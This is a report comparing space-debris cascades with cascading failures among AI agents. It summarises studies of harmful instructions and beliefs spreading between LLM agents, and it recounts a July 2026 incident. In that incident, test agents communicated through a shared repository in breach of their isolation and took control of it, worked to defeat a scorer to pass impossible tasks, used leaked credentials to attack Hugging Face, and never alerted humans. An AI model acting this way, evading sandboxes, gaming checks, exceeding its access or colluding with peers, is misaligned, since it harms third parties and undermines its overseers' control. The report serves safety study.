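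Both studies treated every object as unable to manoeuvre. Lewis and Kessler considered adding avoidance manoeuvres but thought their benefit too uncertain. Radar misses some fragments that can shatter a satellite, and new fragments take time to enter the catalogue. A large fleet also accumulates risk from the many close passes that its operator doesn't dodge because a collision seems too unlikely. In *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026), Lewis wrote that leaving out manoeuvres had probably made the 2025 result too pessimistic, since many of the objects were Starlink satellites, which can dodge.

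That correction matters most at the lower edge of the region, near Starlink's orbits. The finding for altitudes around 900 km predates the large constellations and does not depend on them.

Lewis went further in August 2026, telling Scientific American that above 550 km, debris would keep increasing even if all launches stopped. The formula does not quite support this, because it assumes that the number of intact objects stays constant. Without launches, satellites near 550 km would come down within years, and the threshold would soon stop mattering there. At 900 km, dead satellites and rocket stages stay up for centuries, so the claim is much more likely to hold there. The upper atmosphere is also cooling and thinning, according to the same article. The threshold is proportional to air density, so a 10% drop in density lowers it by 10%.

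### Constellations tested one at a time

In his 2026 study, Lewis adapted the formula to constellations, fleets of satellites that one operator launches and keeps replacing. He asked whether each fleet would produce a growing population of fragments if it were alone in low Earth orbit.

The adapted formula includes satellites climbing to the fleet and descending from it. It also assumes that dodging cuts working satellites' risk of breaking up by 99%. Alone, this would raise the runaway threshold a hundredfold. But Lewis assumes that one satellite in a hundred fails, and dead satellites cannot dodge. Above about 500 km, drag brings them down far more slowly than an engine would, so they accumulate beneath the fleet.

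Lewis calculated thresholds at an altitude of 700 km for a satellite like those of Amazon Leo, with a mass of 490 kg and an average cross-section of 2.3 m². A fleet of these satellites becomes unstable at 4,845 and reaches the runaway threshold at 40,272. For a Starlink satellite of 575 kg and 37 m², the runaway threshold is 16,824. The cross-section is sixteen times larger, but the threshold is only 2.4 times lower, at least partly because the larger surface also increases drag, which brings dead satellites down sooner.

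At 1,800 km there is almost no air to drag debris out of orbit. For the Amazon type, Lewis gives thresholds of 7.3 satellites and less than one. He labels 7.3 the unstable threshold, but his formula always makes the unstable threshold the lower of the two, so the labels appear to be swapped. Blue Origin's proposed Project Sunrise would far exceed both thresholds, with at least 300 satellites in each orbital plane.

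Lewis examined 16 constellations and concluded that six may exceed the runaway threshold and three more the unstable one.

| Constellation | Planned satellites | Result | Basis or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX) | 1,000,000 | Runaway | Also holds for the larger satellite SpaceX describes |
| Cinnamon and Semaphore (E-Space) | 453,963 | Runaway | Only if its 10 kg satellites have no engines |
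| Starcloud | 87,996 | Runaway | Only if later satellites have at least twice the mass and area of the first |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | 51,600 | Runaway | Assumes 300 satellites at 1,800 km |
| Stampede (Cowboy Space) | 20,000 | Runaway | With Starlink-type satellites; unstable with the Amazon type |
| Guowang (China) | 12,992 | Runaway | Uses data on a satellite already in orbit |
| Starlink Generation 3 | 100,000 | Unstable | Uses data on a current Starlink satellite |
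| Eutelsat OneWeb | 637 | Unstable | Runaway if combined with Eutelsat Next, unless satellites last eight years |
| Eutelsat Next | 528 | Unstable | Close to the runaway threshold |

The seven that passed include Amazon Leo, with 7,774 satellites, and a Starlink phone service with 15,000. *Are Mega-Constellations Sleepwalking Low Earth Orbit into Runaway Chaos?* (Tomaswick, 2026) attributes such results partly to altitude, since the Starlink service would fly low enough for drag to clear its fragments quickly. Eutelsat Next, with only 528 satellites, failed because it would fly much higher.

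The count of six depends on uncertain assumptions. In Lewis's first round, which covered 14 constellations, only Starmind and Guowang exceeded the runaway threshold. The other four exceeded it after he changed the assumed satellites or added proposals whose applications left out important details. Design changes can also bring a constellation below the threshold. Telesat's Lightspeed stays below it if its satellites last eight years instead of five, because fewer replacements then have to travel up and down.

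Most of the remaining assumptions favour the operators. The model assumes that each fleet has no neighbours, old debris or abandoned rocket stages around it. It also assumes that every planned avoidance manoeuvre succeeds and that operators properly dispose of 99% of satellites at the end of their lives, a better record than most achieve today. It leaves out explosions and spreads each fleet over a whole sphere, although the actual orbits occupy a smaller volume. More realistic assumptions would lower the thresholds, so better data is unlikely to bring a fleet that is far above its threshold back below it. A fleet below its threshold in the model could still be above it in the real, crowded orbit.

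Lewis argues that licensing misses this kind of risk because regulators usually assess one satellite at a time. They also count its risk of hitting a large object as zero for as long as it can manoeuvre. If a regulator accepts any satellite with less than a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic collision during its life, one satellite at that limit adds very little danger. But a fleet of 100,000 such satellites, replaced every five years, would average 100 catastrophic collisions in each five-year period. Operators can therefore meet every requirement even if the fleet as a whole is above its threshold.

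*Why Mega-Constellations Have a Hidden Space Junk Blind Spot* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports a related objection from Federico Toson of the University of Padua, who argues that the calculation regulators use to call a satellite safe breaks down in crowded orbits. The issue became more pressing on 25 November 2026, when the US Federal Communications Commission approved Starmind. *SpaceX's million-satellite plan sparks fears of collisions in space* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that SpaceX plans to spread the satellites over different altitudes to reduce overlap. Lewis's calculation already accounts for the fleet's planned orbits and still puts the fleet above the runaway threshold.

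### How fast a runaway would be

"Runaway" growth has no limit, but it isn't necessarily fast. Kessler and Anz-Meador simulated the band from 900 to 1,000 km with 400 intact objects and 200 heavy fragments, just above the runaway threshold. The number of fragments took about 100 years to double. In the best case that ignored rocket stages, it levelled off at roughly twice the starting number after a few thousand years.

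The process is slow because each new generation of fragments comes from collisions, which are rare. But doubling the number of intact objects in the band could make the number of fragments grow about ten times as fast, according to Kessler and Anz-Meador.

Kessler wrote in 2009 that he had never meant that a cascade would unfold in days or months. As an example of such a rapid cascade, Kessler and colleagues cite the Japanese animated series *Planetes*, in which billions of pieces quickly cut the Earth off from space. At the densities of 2010, they expected even a significant change in small debris to take decades. They acknowledged that rapid, badly planned expansion in orbit could make this happen much faster, and Kessler listed large constellations among the dangerous activities in his essay. The CRASH Clock, which TechSpot reported at 5.5 days, measures how soon a first collision would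 occur if satellites stopped dodging, not how long a cascade would take.

The record of collisions is too short to settle the matter. Kessler and colleagues counted four accidental collisions between catalogued objects from 1991 to 2009. Only the last, between Iridium 33 and Kosmos 2251, was catastrophic. They expected the next collision within three to six years, and the lower of their two projected rates implies about three more by the end of 2025. But *Space Debris and Launch Denial*, a research note Forethought published in December 2025, cites an ESA count of confirmed collisions that still stands at four. Some collisions may never be confirmed, because a satellite hit by a small fragment can just stop transmitting. Even so, nothing in the count suggests that collisions are already accelerating.

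Some experts doubt that such a simple formula is adequate for modern fleets. In *Planned giant satellite constellations may produce runaway space debris*, a China Science Daily article, Wen (2026) quotes several reactions to Lewis's study. Clayton Swope, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, prefers the more complex models of NASA and ESA, which follow the behaviour of individual satellites. The astronomer Samantha Lawler thinks the study may understate the risk because it considers each fleet alone. Lewis concedes that the model is uncertain but says that decisions have to be made anyway.

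There is some evidence that simple models do well. Kessler and colleagues found that, given the same growth in the catalogue, the 1978 model predicted almost the same number of collisions as NASA's far more detailed one. Lewis and Kessler add that later simulations showed runaway growth in the same altitude regions where the 2001 formula predicted it. Neither comparison tests the treatment of fleets that dodge collisions, which is new in 2026. Running the larger models on Starmind and Guowang would be a much better test.

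Forethought disagrees mainly about the consequences. Its author thinks an accidental cascade is more likely than not within ten years of an "industrial explosion", a period of extremely rapid economic growth, if avoidance and clean-up do not improve and operators keep breaking the rules. But a rocket leaving Earth crosses the debris in minutes, while a satellite stays in it for years. The note puts today's risk at about one lost mission per two million launches. Even if a cascade made the crossing 500,000 times as dangerous, about 78% of launches would still get through. The author calls these estimates rough. They suggest that a cascade would threaten the use of particular orbits much more than access to space.

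### Chance near the threshold

The equations above describe averages, but collisions happen one at a time. *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (Behera, Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) models launches, collisions and removals as events that occur at random times, with fixed average rates, to study the effect of chance. On average, the threshold stays at R = 1.

Random variation in the number of collisions averages out far from the threshold, but near it a chance run of extra collisions can keep growing, because more fragments cause more collisions and larger random swings. Exactly at the threshold, the probability that the fragments ever reach ten times their starting number is one in ten, whereas a calculation based only on averages would predict no change.

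Such an episode is not a permanent runaway. At or below the threshold, the number of fragments eventually falls again in this model, though it may first rise a long way. Above the threshold, the outcome is uncertain in the other direction, since the fragments may die out by luck. The probability of a runaway is

P(runaway) = 1 − e^(−(R − 1)F),

where F is the initial number of fragments.

How much chance matters depends on the number of fragments. With 500,000, as in one of the paper's examples, a runaway is as likely as not when R exceeds 1 by only about 1.4 millionths, so chance decides the outcome only when R is extremely close to 1.

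But the model also assumes that a shattered satellite produces a single heavy fragment. Real break-ups release about a hundred at once, which makes the random swings much larger. With 112 fragments per break-up and only the 200 initial fragments that Kessler and Anz-Meador used for the band from 900 to 1,000 km, the same reasoning gives even odds at an R of about 1.2. For a band like that, chance could matter well away from the threshold. Luck might only delay the growth, however, because the calculation leaves out collisions between satellites, which would supply new fragments and restart the process.

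The random model also shows why a cascade could be hard to notice. The number of satellites quickly settles where launches balance removals, while the number of fragments drifts over much longer periods. Behera and colleagues warn that the satellite count can therefore look normal while fragments build up. A regulator who tracked only working satellites would see a stable fleet for as long as the fleet's owner kept replacing the losses.

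## When failures spread from one AI agent to another

The reproduction number, R, also describes cascades among AI agents, but the quantities that determine it are different. A satellite break-up releases many heavy fragments that rarely hit anything. An AI agent usually reaches far fewer other agents, but each contact can be much more likely to pass on a failure.

Failures spread between agents through text. The text may be a false statement, a belief, a plan or an instruction, and it travels in messages, shared files and the notes that agents keep for later. An agent is affected once it takes up the text and either acts on it or stores it.

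### The reproduction number for agents

In the simplest case,

R = *d* × *q*,

where *d* is the number of other agents that an affected agent reaches and *q* is the probability that a contact makes the recipient affected too. If *q* is 16%, each affected agent must reach more than 1/0.16, or about six, others for the failure to keep spreading. With five contacts, R is 0.8, and a chain that starts with one agent reaches five on average, counting the first. With eight contacts, R is 1.28 and the failure can multiply. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, use the same rule of thumb for ideas that agents pass to one another.

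Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) add recovery in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper on large language model (LLM) agents. An affected agent can recover by dropping the bad plan itself or by being reset by its operator. If an affected agent makes λ contacts a day and a fraction γ of affected agents recover each day, an agent makes λ/γ contacts on average before recovering, so R = λ*q*/γ. Suppose an agent makes two contacts a day and *q* is again 16%. If recovery takes five days on average, R is 1.6. If operators halve that time, R falls to 0.8 and the failure dies out.

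Each affected agent also passes the failure to fewer new agents as it spreads, because more of its contacts already have it. When a share *s* of the agents is still unaffected, each affected agent adds only R × *s* new ones. With an R of 1.6, new cases start to decline once *s* drops below 62.5%. They may never reach zero, though, because an agent that someone has reset can read the same text again. In that case, the failure settles at a steady level.

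None of this determines how often a failure starts. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a failure, a fleet that makes a million independent decisions has a 63% chance of starting at least one. Wu and colleagues stress that safer training on ordinary tasks reduces how many failures start but may leave R, and so the size of each outbreak, unchanged.

### How readily agents adopt a failure

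An agent that almost never starts harmful work may still continue harmful work that another agent started. Wu and colleagues, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, tested this in September with 20 scenarios, covering work such as refunds, medical communication and software releases. Each scenario had three versions: a legitimate task, a direct harmful request, and a job that another agent had apparently begun in an unsafe way. A protected log recorded harm only when the tested agent itself made a prohibited change.

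| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after another agent's unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM-5.3 did harm in 4 of 20 scenarios when someone asked for it directly, but in 11 of 20 when it took over unsafe work. A safety test with only direct requests would miss much of that difference.

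The percentages are rough because each scenario ran only once per condition. A result of zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Wu and colleagues also had to generate the unsafe work with a modified model that rarely refused, because natural examples are hard to collect. They measured effects only as far as the recipient, so the benchmark gives a rough estimate of *q* but not of R.

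An agent can also avoid doing harm without recovering. In a further test, the recipients saw only part of the unsafe work. DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm in any of its 60 runs, but it never completed the task safely. It timed out in 22 runs and left the task unresolved in the other 38.

Papadopoulos and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, tracked how text spread beyond the first agent to receive it. In their August study, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers primed one to promote a belief. Some beliefs were mostly benign, such as devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as AI supremacy over humans. The researchers counted an agent as affected only if its notes at the end clearly promoted the belief. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than benign ones. Agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the belief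 in AI supremacy, while those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

The same study then tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs to exchange messages, and only their files carried over from one meeting to the next. This time the researchers planted requests for actions, from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. Agents that had copied the request into their standing instructions, which they read at every start, passed it on in 55% of meetings. Agents that had saved it in an ordinary file passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they didn't mention it. By the rule of thumb, a request needs about two contacts per agent to spread at the higher rate and about six at the lower.

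More capable models tended to resist, but not reliably. In the chain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly so, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy in the team, so a model's resistance to one kind of text is a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

Beliefs also changed as they spread. Over several meetings, a message about American dominance became a note about agents' dependence on Linux computers, and it kept spreading just as well. An investigator who searched for the original wording would have missed the later cases.

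Because models differ so much in susceptibility, mixing them may protect better against a cascade than against shared errors. If half the agents adopt a text 60% of the time and the other half never do, random contacts succeed 30% of the time, and R is half what it would be if every agent were susceptible. This is an inference from tests where every agent in a group ran on the same model, so mixed groups would need to be tested separately.

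### Who passes it on

A failure can spread between agents that don't communicate directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) simulates workplaces and households in which each person has an assistant with a private memory. The assistants cannot message each other and only read and write the documents that their users share. The researchers planted a message in one document and tracked which assistants took it up and which later documents carried it.

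In 36 settings with 3 to 12 assistants, unaffected assistants usually adopted the message after reading one document that contained it. They did so 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18% to 55% of the documents they read, depending on the model, contained the message, and many affected assistants left it out of what they wrote next. Lack of exposure to the message therefore limited its spread more than resistance did.

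Larger simulations made it possible to measure R. Each had 30 assistants, three tampered documents and up to 60 time steps, and there were three runs for each of four models.

| Model | Assistants affected during a run | R for those affected by step 15 | R for those affected in steps 16 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
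| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.7 |

R began above 1 for every model and fell below it as unaffected assistants ran out. The estimates are imprecise because each early value is based on only 19 to 30 assistants. One assistant that affected 19 others raised the figure for Kimi-K2.6.

The failure spread unevenly. Of all affected assistants, 53% passed nothing on, while the 20% that spread it most caused 69% of transmissions. Some of the 53% had little time left before the run ended, but even among assistants affected in the first 30 steps, 43% passed nothing on. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. Once exposed, well-connected assistants were no more susceptible than others with similar workloads, but they had more readers. Checking the most widely read documents first could therefore prevent a disproportionate share of the spread. GPT-5.6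 Luna was an exception, since none of its assistants affected more than three others.

Documents can also affect other assistants long after they are written. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an assistant wrote a document at step 5 that directly affected 14 others over the next 41 steps. Including the cases those 14 passed on, it accounted for 22 of the run's 30 cases. Elsewhere, a line of transmission stopped for 23 steps and then resumed. Resetting an assistant does not remove the documents it wrote, much as a fragment stays in orbit after the satellite it came from is gone.

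These results assume that an outside online service kept the attacker's message intact. Without the service, assistants that held the message left it out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first hand-off and about 65% at the second and third. The later figures are uncertain because few documents got that far, but chains would probably be much shorter if operators blocked connections to unknown services.

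Some contacts between agents are unplanned. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups for testing agents, in which each run is supposed to be independent. With one tool's default settings, a program in one agent's container (a sealed-off part of a computer) could read data from another's. A different tool gave each run its own network, which blocked the transfer. An operator who counts only planned contacts may therefore underestimate *d*.

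Failures spread less easily when agents have fewer links to one another. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let the primed agent contact only one teammate, which could then contact the rest, far fewer agents adopted the belief.

### Clean-up and warnings

How fast operators would have to act depends on how many contacts agents have as well as how susceptible they are. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for personal agents. On the test machines, a harmful instruction took hold, ran and passed itself on in 40% to 84% of trials, depending on the model. The study then used these rates to project spread through a population of 40,000 agents, about the number of active OpenClaw installations, with five contacts per agent in each cycle of interaction.

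The projection is a model calculation, and no such outbreak has occurred. It treats agents as susceptible again after clean-up, so the number of affected agents settles where new cases balance recoveries:

long-run share affected = 1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + *kq*),

where *k* is the number of contacts per cycle, *q* the success rate and γ the share of affected agents that operators clean up in each cycle. If operators clean up 5%, between 95% and 97% of agents end up affected. If they clean up half, the range is 37% to 58%.

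Zhang and colleagues give an R of 2.0 to 4.2 for these populations, but that counts only the new cases one agent causes in one cycle. An agent keeps spreading the failure until it is cleaned up, and over that whole time R is 21 to 32 with 5% clean-up. To bring the long-run share of affected agents to zero, operators would have to clean up at least 67% of them in every cycle for the most resistant model and 81% for the least resistant. Reducing contacts works better. With one contact per cycle instead of five, cleaning up half the affected agents would be enough at the average success rate.

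The calculation makes pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts and uses the default settings, and that every contact succeeds as often as a laboratory trial, in which the affected agent could try up to three times. In real channels, other messages would compete for attention and people might notice something odd. The direction of the result is still informative. At high contact rates, clean-up has to be very fast if it is the only defence.

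Warning agents takes less effort than cleaning up after a failure, but studies disagree on how well warnings work. Papadopoulos and colleagues added one paragraph to agents' standing instructions that described ideas which try to spread themselves. Adoption of such ideas fell almost to zero and stayed there even when the researchers searched for messages that would overcome the warning. Some warned agents even persuaded affected ones to delete the self-spreading text, so recovery could also spread between agents. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, tried the strictest written cautions they could find in public OpenClaw templates, and the attack success rate fell only from 65% to 37%.

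Differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. The cautions had to withstand repeated attempts, and they worked worst when the harmful instruction arrived inside add-on software that the agent had installed. In that case, half the attempts still succeeded. The experiments also used different models. A short warning seems worth adding, but near-total immunity in one set of tests doesn't guarantee protection against instructions that arrive by other routes.

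Technical barriers do not depend on the agent's judgement. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's optional isolated mode, which discards an agent's changes to its own instructions, stopped the spread in every trial. Yet none of the 82 public configuration files they could analyse had it switched on. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a filter that checks notes before an assistant saves them. The filter caught all 104 sets of notes that contained the main planted message. One version, which checked whether an instruction came from someone other than the user, wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless sets.

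### Tipping points and take-off

A calculation with R assumes that one contact can be enough to spread a failure. Social conventions work differently, because an agent that hears one dissenter among many conforming partners may have no reason to change. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which two agents each say a word and both gain if the words match. Each agent remembers its recent meetings, and after many rounds the population usually settles on one word.

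A committed minority is a group of agents set to repeat a rival word whatever happens. Below a critical size, the minority changes little, but above it the whole population switches to the rival word. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) measured this critical size in groups of language-model agents. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that it ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model. Experiments with people gave 25%. The range across models is too wide to give a general figure for AI agents.

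In those measurements, any agent could meet any other. In October, Passaro and colleagues tested what happens when agents have fixed partners. They simulated populations of 10,000 agents that copied the word choices of four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, because querying the real models so many times would have cost too much. They then searched for the smallest minority that overturned the established word in at least half the runs.

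The size of the critical minority depended heavily on where its members sat in the network. In a network where a few agents, called hubs, have many more links than the rest, the median critical minority was 3% when its members occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they occupied the least connected places. In a population of 10,000, about 260 agents at the hubs could have the same effect as 1,600 placed at random. In a network with more even links, the corresponding figures were 6%, 13% and 15%.

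For most models, a fixed network was also easier to tip than a population in which every agent met every other. A laboratory that tests freely mixing agents could therefore overestimate how stable they are. But Llama's preferred words became harder to overturn on sparse networks, and seven combinations of model, word pair and placement switched only when every agent was committed. Choosing between two words is also far simpler than deciding whether to follow a harmful plan.

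Population size can create a threshold of its own. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider agents that gain access to computers without permission and start more agents there. If each agent works alone, doubling the population doubles both the gains and the losses, so size makes no difference to whether the population grows. If they cooperate, a larger group may succeed more often. The model is

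τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*[κ*p*(*N*) − μ].

Here *N* is the number of agents, τ the length of an attempt, and *p*(*N*) the chance that a joint attempt by *N* agents succeeds. A success adds κ new agents per existing one, and a fraction μ of the agents disappears during each attempt, for example through detection. The population grows when *p*(*N*) exceeds μ/κ. The reproduction number R is κ*p*(*N*)/μ, which rises with the size of the population. R also rises with population in the orbital case, where it is proportional to the number of intact objects.

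In a worked example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to hold their numbers. R is 0.5 and the group shrinks. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls slowly as the group grows, in proportion to *N*^(−β), with β = 0.035. The critical size is then

*N*_crit = 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463.

A developer that tested 16 agents would see no growth, although 500 of the same agents could take off.

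The threshold of 463 applies only to this example, because it is very sensitive to β. Doubling β to 0.07 lowers it to about 86, and halving β instead raises it to about 13,400. Only measurements at several population sizes could narrow this range, and they are scarce. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published tests of cooperating agents on security-related tasks stop at 16. Crawley and Tanaka's theory also assumes that larger groups are no easier to detect. If losses rose with group size, the threshold could rise or disappear.

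| Threshold | What has to exceed it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number | New cases per affected agent, above 1 | Measured in simulations, early R of 1.3 to 2.1 |
| Committed minority | Share of agents that never give way | Measured in simulations, 2% to 67% by model |
| Network position | The same share, given where its members sit | Simulated from older models, medians of 3% to 35% |
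| Population size | Number of cooperating agents | Theory only |

A measure aimed at one of these thresholds may not affect another. For example, cleaning up affected agents lowers R but does not change how many well-placed dissenters it takes to overturn a convention.

### From simulations to deployed agents

The experiments show that widely used models can pass a harmful instruction through several agents without anyone directing each step. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the longest chain reached eight assistants. These results are much stronger evidence than an analogy with disease or debris.

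These experiments are weaker evidence of how often this would happen outside a laboratory. In every case, researchers planted the first failure. They also searched for texts that spread well, often using the same models they then tested. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the search took 109 trial runs with GPT-OSS-120B but 4,002 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Accidental errors aren't selected for how well they spread, so their *q* may be far lower. A determined attacker, however, could search for longer than the researchers did.

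The settings also made spread easier. Papadopoulos and colleagues connected the agents automatically, and most of the agents had little else to do. Agents that did have tasks often got distracted and never passed the text on. When the researchers built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the same search methods failed to produce a text that spread well through posts. Unrelated posts diluted the message, and agents trusted it less.

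Evidence from real networks is consistent with this so far. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts on the real Moltbook within 72 hours that contained hidden or open instructions for AI readers. But Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading text there and no sign that any had spread very successfully. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through a shared message board, though Wu and colleagues point out that many may have found the board independently.

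So an R above 1 is plausible for some deployed agents, particularly where they share many documents, run on one susceptible model and can edit their own standing instructions. Nobody has measured it. Measuring it would require records from a single deployment of what each agent read, what it wrote afterwards, who read that, and how long each affected agent went uncorrected. The simulations count time in steps and cycles, so even with a reliable R from them, an operator would not know whether they had minutes or weeks to respond.

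## The July 2026 incident: 1,200 agents and one shared repository

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike in the laboratory studies, no researcher planted the first message, so the incident is a good test of how well the ideas of common cause, cascade and overload describe real agents.

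Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Notes in a shared repository

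OpenAI tests how well its models can attack software to decide what safeguards they need. One test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. But all the agents installed software from the same internal package repository, where they could see traces of one another's activity.

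Agents had been using this gap since the spring. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the repository asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and leave their own. By late June, agents had gained administrator control of the repository. On 4 July, they used the repository so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

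Agents were posting again within a day. The message board that most of them eventually used began late on 8 July, when an agent stuck on its task asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of these agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to check their methods and reject such answers. They tried to learn how the scorer worked, and some looked for clues in records of earlier tests on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found other people's login credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them on the board. Early the next morning an agent gained access to part of Hugging Face's systems, and by the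 afternoon about 700 agents were taking part in the attack. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

### The detection record

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack.

| Date | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI reports none |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to agents using the repository as a message board | Staff advise that the test need not stop |
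| 5 July | Staff investigating the outage find that someone has taken control of the repository | OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing two days later |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds credentials that Hugging Face has already identified as stolen | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |

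Almost eleven days passed between the first new message and the alert on 19 July. The earlier warning is more troubling, because on 27 June staff knew that agents were communicating and which test they came from. OpenAI concedes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the messages. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that the company had withdrawn agents' ability to post messages after the outage, but the agents found another way to post. The company had closed particular routes but left in place a shared service that agents could write to.

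Hugging Face noticed the attack first, but could not see how many agents were behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", in the singular. The companies connected their investigations only after comparing evidence. This attribution problem arises whenever an attack crosses from one organisation to another.

No agent warned a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. Some of these saw no way to report the problem, and others raised it on the message board instead.

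OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, so a different kind of failure would be a harder test.

### Common cause and contagion

The incident combined several mechanisms. A common cause led many agents to look for a way around the rules, and specific plans then spread among them through messages.

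The common cause was a set of tasks that many agents could not solve as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The benchmark's developers had not meant to include impossible tasks, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is usable. They estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved using the intended flaw.

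The agents also had similar training. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier message board, and found that training had reinforced unauthorised communication. Because the model had already learned this behaviour, erasing the messages in July could not remove it.

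Some agents had the same idea without any contact. The agent that started the main board did not know that another board had opened about five hours earlier. Agents also invented personal mailboxes twice, about five hours apart. Nobody used the first mailbox, and Wijk and colleagues believe the second inventor came up with the idea independently. Later, an agent looked at another's new mailbox within minutes of its creation and copied it. The same behaviour can arise from a common cause and then spread by contagion, so we cannot separate the two by counting how many agents show it.

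Having an impossible task was not enough to make an agent join. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If it had spread the tasks evenly over 20,000 of them, about 4,400 would have received an unsolved one, more than three times the number that used the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part, so many of the others may have stopped too soon.

The attack gives the clearest evidence of contagion. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% once one agent showed that it could get in. Most of the others relied on credentials and methods that a few agents shared, and they probably would not have attacked Hugging Face without those few. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers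 doing it. We should continue." Its reasons included both the common cause, an impossible task, and the behaviour of other agents.

The jump from 20% to 90% is weak evidence of a tipping point, because the agents also heard that the attack had worked. That news could have persuaded them regardless of how many others had joined.

Ordinary mistakes also spread, which laboratory studies with carefully chosen messages could not show. One agent noticed the interval between two waves of sandbox restarts, predicted another wave after the same interval, and persuaded other agents to hurry their plans. The wave did not arrive when predicted. Agents had quickly disproved an earlier forecast of this kind, so they could use the board to correct errors as well as spread them.

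The agents' most consequential mistake was believing that a scorer would check their methods. Agents got this idea from the published paper on ExploitGym and repeated it to newcomers. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have scored full marks with the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat the check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

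Access keys and code outlasted the agents that left them behind, as the shared documents did in the simulations. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found these and used them to regain control of the repository. This is the closest parallel in the incident to orbital debris, although an operator can delete a file far more easily than remove a fragment from orbit.

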